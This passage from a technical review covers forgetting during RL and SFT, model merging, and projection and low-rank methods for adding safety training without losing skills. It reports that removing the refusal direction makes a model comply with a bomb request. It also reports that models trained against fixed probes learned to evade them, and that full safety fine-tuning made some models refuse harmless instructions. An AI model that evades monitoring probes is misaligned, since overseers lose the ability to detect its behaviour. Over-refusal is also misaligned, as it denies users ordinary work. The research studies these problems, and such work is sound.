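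Merging specialists works much better after RL than after SFT. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, adding up the specialists' changes left the merged model 16.4 points below the original after SFT and 3.3 points above it after RL. The paper says the RL merge kept about 95% of the specialists' performance, but that figure includes what the original model could already do. The specialists had gained 6.5 points, so merging kept about half of the improvement. A short round of further training on 5% of the data raised the merged model's gain to 8.0 points.

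The researchers attribute the difference to the size and direction of the updates. In the smaller model, the SFT updates were more than 200 times as large as the RL updates. The SFT updates for different tasks also pointed in overlapping directions, while the RL updates were almost at right angles to each other.

Their theoretical explanation is that the advantages in each GRPO group add up to zero, so whatever all the answers have in common cancels out of the update. If every sampled answer opens with the same phrase, RL doesn't reinforce the phrase, whereas SFT reinforces every word of its examples. This argument gives only upper limits on how strongly the gradients can conflict, and Ding and colleagues show that tasks can interfere even when their gradients are nearly at right angles.

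*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two approaches for RL on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All runs started from the same SFT checkpoint. The researchers produced the merged model in the table by distillation, as in the safety method OPSA, with a specialist teacher for each kind of prompt. Each row gives the scores on one test, and the specialist in that row is the one trained for the test's field.

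| Test | Specialist | Mixed RL | Merged by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (use of software tools) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

Across all nine tests, mixed RL averaged 61.2, distillation 61.6, and the best method of merging weights without further training 61.0. These differences are too small to choose between the methods, but mixed RL used 58% as much computing time as training the specialists and distilling them. When the specialists trained for 200 steps each, so that their total matched the 1,000 steps of mixed RL, merging them averaged 57.0.

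Joint training both helped and harmed the same skill, which the average scores don't show. According to the paper's text, mixed RL did better than the mathematics specialist on 16 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, worse on 11 and the same on three, but the paper's per-problem results show 12 gains, nine losses and nine ties. Four problems account for most of the gains, including one where accuracy rose from 5% to 55%. Without those four, the mixed model would have scored slightly below the specialist. Many of the other differences are small enough to be chance, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

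RL changed roughly 30% of the weights in each specialist, and the sets of changed weights overlapped far more than expected by chance (0.47 compared with 0.18). Where they overlapped, the changes were not orthogonal but pointed in slightly similar directions, especially among mathematics, programming and science. Tasks can evidently coexist either because their updates are similar or because they are unrelated.

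Mixed RL did greatly weaken one skill that the nine tests didn't measure, the model's ability to judge its own reasoning. The researchers showed each model its reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was sound enough to support a correct one. The SFT checkpoint judged correctly 83% of the time and the merged models 81% to 82%, but the mixed model scored only 58% overall and 27.5% on instruction-following prompts. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each model judged a different set of reasoning and the test used a single prompt. Still, two models with nearly equal benchmark averages differed by more than 20 points on this skill, which no reward had measured.

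## Why can a later training stage undo an earlier one?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues taught a small model four tasks by SFT. Its logic score collapsed when they taught the tasks one after another, but not when they mixed them. Researchers call such a loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

### Nothing protects the earlier lesson

Each new training stage minimises a new loss, *L*<sub>new</sub>, which has no term for the earlier stage's loss or reward. Ordinary training therefore never computes the old loss's gradient, and its updates can change the shared weights in ways that ruin the earlier skill.

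Later training can undo earlier training, but it doesn't have to. A large network can solve a new task in many ways, and *L*<sub>new</sub> can be equally low whether the solution keeps the earlier skills or destroys them. The solution the model reaches depends on its starting point, the data and the training method. Plaut's agents, for example, kept most of their safety training through a later stage of helpfulness training.

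Some forgetting is also easy to reverse. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which lost abilities came back after a little retraining, and other work in which a well-chosen prompt was enough. Abilities that return this easily were probably still in the weights.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some by SFT and some by RL, with different settings, and kept only those near each method's trade-off frontier. Other models wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty.

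As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six general tests hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the general tests. On chemistry, SFT produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent it.

This design compares the two methods at equal gains, unlike the studies of reasoning and safety. But none of the six tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests, so it is unclear whether RL protects safety in the same way.

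### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because it finds solutions closer to the original model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y|x)\,\|\,\pi(y|x)\big)\right]$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the original model and π is the fine-tuned one. The divergence takes them in the reverse of the order used in the usual training penalty, so it averages over answers the original model would give and is large when fine-tuning makes those answers very unlikely. In the first section's example of a model fine-tuned to answer "yes" 90% or 99% of the time, this order gives 0.51 or 1.61, while the usual order gives 0.37 or 0.64.

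They tested the idea on a toy problem that allowed hundreds of runs. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

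The toy problem also let the researchers construct the ideal training data. In an invented example, the network is given an even digit and assigns 40% probability to the label "4", 9% to "8", 1% to "0" and 50% to the odd labels combined. The closest distribution that is always correct removes the odd labels and rescales the rest to 80%, 18% and 2%. Its KL divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original), is 0.69. Labelling every even digit "0", as one of the SFT datasets did, is just as accurate but gives a divergence of 4.6.

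SFT on the ideal labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on rather than from the algorithm.

RL tends towards the solution closest to the starting model because it samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more probable. With a right-or-wrong reward, this amounts to removing the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest correct solution, but they acknowledge that the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

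Learning from wrong answers, which RL does and SFT does not, doesn't seem to explain why RL forgets less. On the chemistry task, an RL method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while an off-policy method that learned from both correct and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

The popular explanation that RL changes only a small share of the weights may rest on a rounding artefact. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. The 16-bit format had rounded many tiny changes to zero.

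### How fresh the training data must be

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models, and the table shows the two larger ones. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers used for SFT.

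| Model and method | IFEval (instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT improved IFEval performance more than RL did, which may account for some of its extra forgetting there. That can't explain the difference on Countdown, where RL's gain was more than twice SFT's and came with no loss on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models on IFEval. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation also caused little forgetting. On-policy data is therefore the most likely reason that RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

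The model doesn't have to write new training answers at every step to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers that the original model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy was about the same as with ordinary SFT or higher. In the safety experiments with OPSA, training on the model's current responses also damaged reasoning less than training on responses saved beforehand.

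The theory of closest solutions does not easily explain why training on the saved answers failed. Correct answers sampled from the original model follow the ideal distribution exactly, yet SFT on them moved the smallest Llama model far from its original, with a KL divergence of 39.3 on MMLU compared with 4.1 for RL. Perhaps the model memorised the particular answers in a fixed sample instead of learning the distribution they came from.

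Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. The correlation is low partly because they pooled 18 runs on three very different tasks. SFT on Countdown gave divergences of about 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 61 on the other tasks, though the forgetting was often similar. Within IFEval, ranking the six runs by divergence gives the same order as ranking them by forgetting. MMLU has exceptions, such as the smallest Llama model, which had a higher divergence when it trained on the larger model's answers than on its own (48.4 compared with 39.3) but forgot less (28.9 points compared with 34.6).

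KL divergence thus separates RL from SFT well, but a given value doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting. The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is stronger, because both groups found this through different experiments. But on-policy data doesn't always prevent it. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

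### When the order of training matters

Cai, Liang and colleagues used RL to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model on mathematics and general chat in both orders, with two passes through each dataset (*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, 2026).

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
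| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

Training on mathematics before chat left the chat score 9.6 points lower than training on chat alone. Because chat came last, the model had learned less of it rather than forgotten it, an effect that Cai and colleagues call rigidity. The paper reports a 1.3-point loss in mathematics when chat came first, but the scores give a loss of 0.9 points.

Forgetting was also uneven. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, while training on chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 1.3. The two scales aren't comparable, however, because one of the three chat tests runs from −100 to 100. Another chat test, AlpacaEval, accounts for about three quarters of the 9.6-point gap.

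The proposed explanation for rigidity is entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training on mathematics usually lowers entropy, and training on chat raises it. A model that starts chat training with low entropy produces fewer kinds of reply, so RL has fewer good ones to reinforce. A model that starts mathematics training with high entropy produces more varied attempts. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with tasks that keep entropy high.

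They measured entropy but didn't change it independently, so they haven't shown that it causes rigidity. Their results on Llama-3.1-8B also contradict the advice, so the better order evidently depends on the model. That model scored 31.0 on chat when trained on mathematics first, slightly more than the 29.2 from chat training alone, but −0.1 when trained on chat first.

The length of each stage also matters. After four passes of chat and two of mathematics, Qwen scored 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, about as well as the two specialists in the table. Doubling the mathematics stage lowered the chat score to 40.3 and didn't improve the mathematics score.

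When a third stage trained Qwen to follow instructions, its mathematics score stayed at 59.9 if chat training had come first but fell to 0.9 if mathematics training had. The model may have stopped using the expected answer format rather than lost its mathematical ability. In preliminary runs, mathematics scores dropped sharply during chat training unless the mathematics stage had also rewarded a strict format.

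### Modular gradient surgery

Cai and colleagues propose training on both tasks at once instead of in separate stages, while correcting conflicts between the tasks' gradients. Earlier methods compare the gradients across the whole network, so they can miss the conflicts that Ding and colleagues found within modules. Modular gradient surgery instead applies gradient projection separately in each module, such as one layer's attention block, and corrects both tasks' gradients.

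| Mixed training on mathematics and chat | Qwen: mathematics / chat / overall | Llama: mathematics / chat / overall |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.9 / 38.0 / 40.4 | 34.1 / 23.4 / 25.9 |
| Whole-network surgery | 58.7 / 49.4 / 44.2 | 37.3 / 28.5 / 30.1 |
| Modular surgery | 60.0 / 50.6 / 44.9 | 33.5 / 32.8 / 30.2 |

The overall score also includes tests of instruction following and general ability. The modular version beats the whole-network one by only 0.7 and 0.1 points, so most of the gain comes from correcting the gradients at all. When the researchers added instruction following as a third training task, the modular version's advantage over uncorrected training on Qwen shrank to 0.4 points. The method needs the data and rewards for every task at once, so it can't help a developer who has only a finished model and new training data.

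### Projecting a safety update

Other methods keep the stages separate but restrict the directions in which the later one can move the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call theirs OGPSA. Every few steps, it computes the gradients of the loss on small samples of general data, such as examples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes from the safety gradient everything that lies along those directions. With one general direction, *u*, scaled to length 1, the corrected gradient is

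$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u\rangle\, u$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its general loss is (3, 4), so the unit vector in that direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of its safety loss is (1, −2).

1. The inner product of the safety gradient with *u* is 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. It is negative, so a step that improves safety would damage general skills.
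2. Subtracting −1 times *u* gives the corrected gradient, (1.6, −1.2).
3. Training moves against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the original update is (−0.1, 0.2), which lowers the safety loss by about 0.5 but raises the general loss by about 0.5.
4. The corrected update is (−0.16, 0.12). It lowers the safety loss by about 0.4 and leaves the general loss unchanged, because 3 × (−0.16) + 4 × 0.12 = 0.

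To a first approximation, safety improves four fifths as fast and general skills do not decline. Unlike gradient surgery, OGPSA removes the shared part even when the two gradients have a positive inner product, so it also discards updates that would have improved both safety and general skills.

The next table shows the results for SFT followed by DPO on safety data. Each cell gives the score before safety training, after ordinary safety training, and after safety training with OGPSA. Higher scores are better.

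| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 | 15.8 / 59.4 / 45.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness) | 77.6 / 66.9 / 72.4 | 46.3 / 34.5 / 43.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 / 72.1 / 70.6 | 71.1 / 69.0 / 70.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 / 0.5 / 3.0 | 1.9 / 0.3 / 3.3 |

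OGPSA recovered almost all of Qwen's loss in instruction following and more than half of Llama's, though it also left Llama less safe than ordinary training did. The paper's headline measure, the average gain, rose from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. This measure is less informative because it averages the percentage changes on ten tests, and SimpleQA scores are so low that a change of three points dominates the average. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained on Qwen. On Llama it contributes 15.8 points, which is more than Llama's total gain of 13.2 points.

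### Updates that general prompts never notice

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the network's internal signals instead of its loss. Their method, NSPO, passes 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming through the original model and records the inputs to each weight matrix *W*. If *K* contains those inputs, an update Δ with Δ*K* = 0 leaves the matrix's output unchanged:

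$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

Such updates lie in the null space of *K*. NSPO finds the directions in which the general inputs hardly vary and projects the safety gradient onto them. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-weight example, except that the recorded inputs replace the general gradient.

After RL on 11,000 safety prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the dangerous requests in HarmBench, down from 13.8%. Its mathematics, programming and knowledge scores stayed level or rose slightly. Llama3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but its AlpacaEval score also fell, from 96.2 to 93.2. None of the tests specifically measured over-refusal.

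Niu and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. With the penalty, they kept their ability but were much less safe. On-policy data alone didn't prevent forgetting here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the safety classifier rewarded only harmlessness, so a model could score well by becoming less useful.

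NSPO changed the weights more than GRPO did, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of forgetting. But NSPO doesn't completely remove the trade-off. Recording more general examples leaves fewer free directions. In the experiments, this preserved general skills better but made the models less safe.

### How curvature can undo the protection

Projection guarantees only that a small step is harmless at the point where one calculates it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this guarantee is not enough. They study the opposite problem, where later training on a harmless task damages safety, but the same geometry applies to both.

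Suppose that *x* and *y* are two weights, both zero at the start, and that safety depends only on *y*. The harm is ½λ*y*², where λ measures how sharply safety worsens as *y* moves away from zero. The new task has the loss *L* = *x* + *xy*. Its gradient is (1 + *y*, *x*), which is (1, 0) at the start, so the first step changes only *x* and looks perfectly safe. But once *x* has moved, the gradient has a *y* component too. After a short training time *t*, measured in continuous small steps,

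$$x \approx -t, \qquad y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}t^2, \qquad \text{harm} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. Damage that is invisible at first can therefore seem to appear suddenly. Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time early in training. The proof requires three conditions:

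- Safety depends sharply on a small number of directions in the weights, an assumption that the next section examines.
- The new task's gradient initially avoids those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them.

The paper calls the resulting damage inevitable, but that is true only if all three conditions hold. The experiments support the first and don't measure the third. Fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. This confirms that harmless data can damage safety, but not that curvature is responsible. The same data raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA the score didn't rise.

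Experiments with OGPSA give more direct evidence that safe directions change during training. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO and recalculated the general directions every five steps, the SimpleQA score stayed at 3.35%. When they calculated the directions only once, the score fell to 1.50%, about the same as the 1.57% without any projection. Frequent recalculation therefore partly answers the curvature argument, and Springer and colleagues allow for it themselves.

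NSPO should be less vulnerable on the examples it records. If Δ*K* is exactly zero in every layer, the model's output on those examples stays the same however large the update. In practice, the general inputs vary slightly even in the directions NSPO treats as free, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts unlike the 1,000 it recorded.

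## Do safety dispositions compete with skills for capacity?

Projection methods such as NSPO can work only if a network has directions that its general skills do not use. The idea that safety makes a model less intelligent assumes instead that the network is nearly full, so learning anything new must displace something already learned. "Capacity" can mean at least three things in this argument, and each leads to a different prediction.

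### Three meanings of capacity

Capacity can mean the amount of information a network's weights can store. It can also mean room in the network's internal representations. Each layer turns every token in a prompt into an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. They probably represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Capacity can also mean the amount of change that fine-tuning permits, which depends on the training settings.

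| Kind of capacity | What limits it | Prediction if it is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Number of weights | Larger models lose less skill |
| Representation | Width, the number of dimensions in an activation | Wider models lose less, except where safety and the skill are related in content |
| Permitted change | LoRA rank or KL penalty | Growth alone doesn't help, but a higher rank or weaker penalty does |

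### Refusal from a rank-1 update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, restricted the permitted change almost as much as possible. They trained DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the dataset that produced the large safety tax described earlier. They fully fine-tuned one version of each model for five passes through the data, and trained another for ten passes with a rank-1 LoRA update applied only to the MLP layers, which transform each token's activation separately.

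The rank-1 models refused harmful requests about as reliably as the fully fine-tuned ones, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion one at competition mathematics, while the 7-billion one improved. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted every model after each pass, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a favorable stopping point.

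A LoRA update can be merged into the existing weights without making the network larger, so these networks had enough capacity for both refusal and reasoning.

The results also don't fit the idea that the updates were too restricted, because loosening the restrictions didn't help. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 update gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA, while full fine-tuning spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers. Tighter restrictions also worked. Training one of the three matrices in each MLP was as good as training all three, and better for programming. Further restricting the update to 16 middle layers out of 48 did little or no harm.

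But a low rank doesn't guarantee success. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a rank-16 update on unrewritten refusals left three safety scores unchanged, so other training settings evidently matter too.

### Why spare rank can do harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simple linear model that has learned an old task and now trains on a new one. The two tasks use separate input directions, but the new task's inputs contain faint noise along the old task's directions. The correct output for the new task doesn't depend on that noise, so full fine-tuning teaches the model to output nothing along those directions, which erases the old skill completely.

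A LoRA update can change only a few directions. It uses them on the new task first, because mistakes there cost more, and only the spare ones go towards erasing the old skill. If the new task needs rank *r*<sub>new</sub> and the update has rank *r*, the damage is approximately limited by

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D}$$

Here *C* is the loss of a model that always outputs zero on the old task, and *D* is the old skill's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions it spans. If *D* is 118.5, one spare rank can destroy at most about 0.8% of the skill. The limit rises to 6.5% if *D* is 15.5 and to 83% if *D* is 1.2. In simulations, a wide range of ranks worked when *D* was 118.5, a narrow range worked when it was 15.5, and none worked when it was 1.2.

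The theory assumes that the two tasks use separate directions, so it can't show whether that is true of safety and reasoning. It does show that a model can forget a skill even when it has enough capacity.

It also predicts that LoRA will fail when the skill to be preserved is simple. To check this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse and measured its instruction following with three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They argue that instruction following has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, but they measured neither. LoRA could equally have failed because the model was much smaller than the others and of a different kind.

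### Low-rank safety training on chat models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests) paired with safe responses. One of the fully fine-tuned versions was also trained on 12,000 general examples. The rank-8 LoRA version was trained only on the safety data. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in percent.

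| Model and test | Original | Full, safety data only | Full, mixed data | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: successful jailbreaks | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MATH-500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: successful jailbreaks | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
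| Llama-3.1-8B: MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B: successful jailbreaks | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B: MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B: MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |

After full fine-tuning on safety data, Llama and Mistral scored far below the roughly 25% that guessing would get on MMLU's four-option questions. Lost knowledge alone can't explain scores that low. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless instructions, so much of the apparent loss of capability here is over-refusal, a change in disposition.

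After safety training with LoRA, scores on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers to instructions, fell by 0.1% for Qwen, 1.6% for Llama and 5.3% for Mistral. Low-rank safety training can evidently largely preserve instruction following, at least in models of this size. This weakens the intrinsic-dimension explanation for the failure at 1.5 billion parameters.

Mou and colleagues also added safety in three rounds, each covering new kinds of attack. If capacity were nearly used up, later rounds should have done more damage, but the losses were small and didn't accelerate. Llama's MMLU score went from 54.5 to 54.1, 53.5 and 53.7, and its MT-Bench score fell by 3.6% in total. Over the same rounds, the rate of successful jailbreaks against Llama on one test fell from 10.8% to 4.2%, 0.8% and 0.2%.

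### How orthogonal are the safety updates?

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to orthogonality between its safety update and the original weights. For each weight matrix, they took the eight input directions to which the original matrix responds most strongly and the eight to which the safety update does. They then measured the similarity of the closest pair across the two sets, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical, and reported the matrices with the highest similarity for each method. These values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

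LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so the size of the update doesn't explain the difference. But LoRA's changes moved activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. LoRA updates trained on finance or programming examples were more similar to the original matrices than safety updates were, and they damaged general skills more.

These results don't show that safety occupies a separate space. Random directions would score roughly 0.06 on the same measure in models this wide, so the LoRA updates are about as unrelated to the original matrix's strongest directions as random directions would be. Eight directions are also a small fraction of the thousands in each matrix, and skills may depend on the rest. The measure is also sensitive to the number of directions compared. Similarity rose sharply when Mou and colleagues compared more directions than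 the update's rank, even though the extra ones contribute nothing to the update.

### The search for a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for weight directions that matter only for safety. They took the strongest directions in the weight changes from alignment or safety training as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safe models further on mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace.

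Updates inside the subspace improved the models' math performance more than equally large updates in random directions did, but they also made the models more harmful when the training data were harmful. Directions in the subspace therefore amplify whatever the model is learning.

The researchers next mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture raised its GSM8K score from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the candidate directions from the update lowered both scores, and it lowered the GSM8K score more than removing random directions did. If the candidate directions had been specific to safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness without lowering the GSM8K score.

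Comparing the updates directly gave a similar result. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed alignment update. The result was also similar for activations, since those from harmful prompts weren't consistently more like each other than like those from mathematics problems.

This is consistent with the low similarities in Mou and colleagues' study, which compared safety updates with the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with one another. A safety update can be unrelated to a matrix's strongest original directions and still use the directions that mathematics training changes.

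The study's title is too strong, though. The tests focus on directions that account for much of the weight changes or activations, so they could miss a single direction that determines whether the model refuses, which might account for very little of either. Zhu and colleagues' probe reliably separated harmful from harmless requests, so some direction in the activations must distinguish them.

### No stable safety region

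Other researchers have tried to find the individual weights or neurons responsible for safety, so that developers could freeze them during later training. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked whether four such methods find the same region when the harmful prompts change. They ran each method on each of ten datasets and divided the number of components selected every time by the number selected at least once, so a perfectly stable method would score 1.

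Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72. One method, which works on LoRA weights, scored only 0.01 on a Mistral model. The researchers couldn't reproduce another method, which looks for whole layers. When they removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests, scores for weights and neurons fell to between 0.14 and 0.37. Refusing a dangerous request requires understanding it, so some overlap with general skills is unavoidable.

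A score of 0.28 is still well above what chance would produce. In one test, each dataset was used to select the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, and the score was 0.29. Ten random selections of that size would have almost no weights in common. The methods therefore seem to find a real core of weights, but its boundary is uncertain and depends on the prompts. With one method, adding a dataset from a different source shrank the shared region by 24%. A developer who froze the region found with one dataset could miss weights that matter for other dangers.

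### Freezing what two tasks share

Overlap alone doesn't prove that shared components cause interference. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* by freezing the shared components in models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The tasks were sentiment classification, translation and question answering.

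1. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to each task, and took the components joined by the 400 most important connections.
2. They found the components that mattered for both tasks in a pair.
3. They froze these and fine-tuned everything else on the first task.
4. They tested the second task and compared it with the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

Freezing improved performance on the second task in all nine comparisons, with relative gains of 2.05% to 84.34%. The largest gain was in translation after training on question answering.

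This is better evidence than a correlation, but the experiment had no control that froze an equal number of random components. Freezing any components might reduce the damage by limiting how much the network changes. The experiment also reports only the second task's results, so we don't know how well the first task was learned with the shared components frozen. If it was learned equally well, the network had room for both tasks. If it was learned less well, the tasks may have competed for those components. None of the tasks involved safety, so the experiment shows at most how interference can arise.

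### How a small update can control a large system

A rank-1 update can change a model's safety behaviour even if that behaviour depends on components the whole model shares. The model recognises dangerous requests using the general understanding of language it gained in pretraining, so changing how it responds to them may take only a small adjustment.

Adding a rank-1 update to a weight matrix *W* changes its output for an activation *x* like this:

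$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

The update measures how far *x* points along direction *a*, and adds that much of direction *b* to the output. Suppose *a* detects signs of harm already present in the activation, and *b* leads towards refusal. If *a* · *x* is 5 for a request to build a weapon and 0.1 for an algebra problem, the update pushes the first strongly towards refusal and barely affects the second. A small update can therefore change whether the model refuses, though it still relies on computation the model already has.

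Work on the refusal direction supports the idea of a narrow control point. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r* removes the direction from the activations. In an example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Llama 3 8B refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but a copy with the direction removed complies.

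The junction explanation fits the small shifts that Mou and colleagues saw on harmless prompts and the large ones they saw on jailbreaks. It also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that ten refusal examples were nearly enough. It is still a hypothesis, however, because none of these studies traced what a rank-1 safety update reads and writes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) notes that results of this kind show that a few parameters can have a large effect, but don't show that a behaviour occupies a fixed number of them.

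### Refusal is only one safety disposition

Refusal may be unusually easy to add, because it is one simple response to many requests. A model can also be harmless without it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* retrained a Llama model whose refusal direction had been removed, using probes that detect harmful content in activations. The retrained model rarely refused, and often reinterpreted dangerous requests as innocent ones instead. For example, it answered a question about a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. It was also robust to attempts to remove the refusal direction again.

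The same paper trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to be more honest. The researchers trained probes to distinguish honest from dishonest answers, then used a LoRA update to move the activations of the model's own answers towards the honest side. A KL penalty limited changes on ordinary prompts. The researchers kept updating the probes because models trained against fixed probes learned to evade them while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

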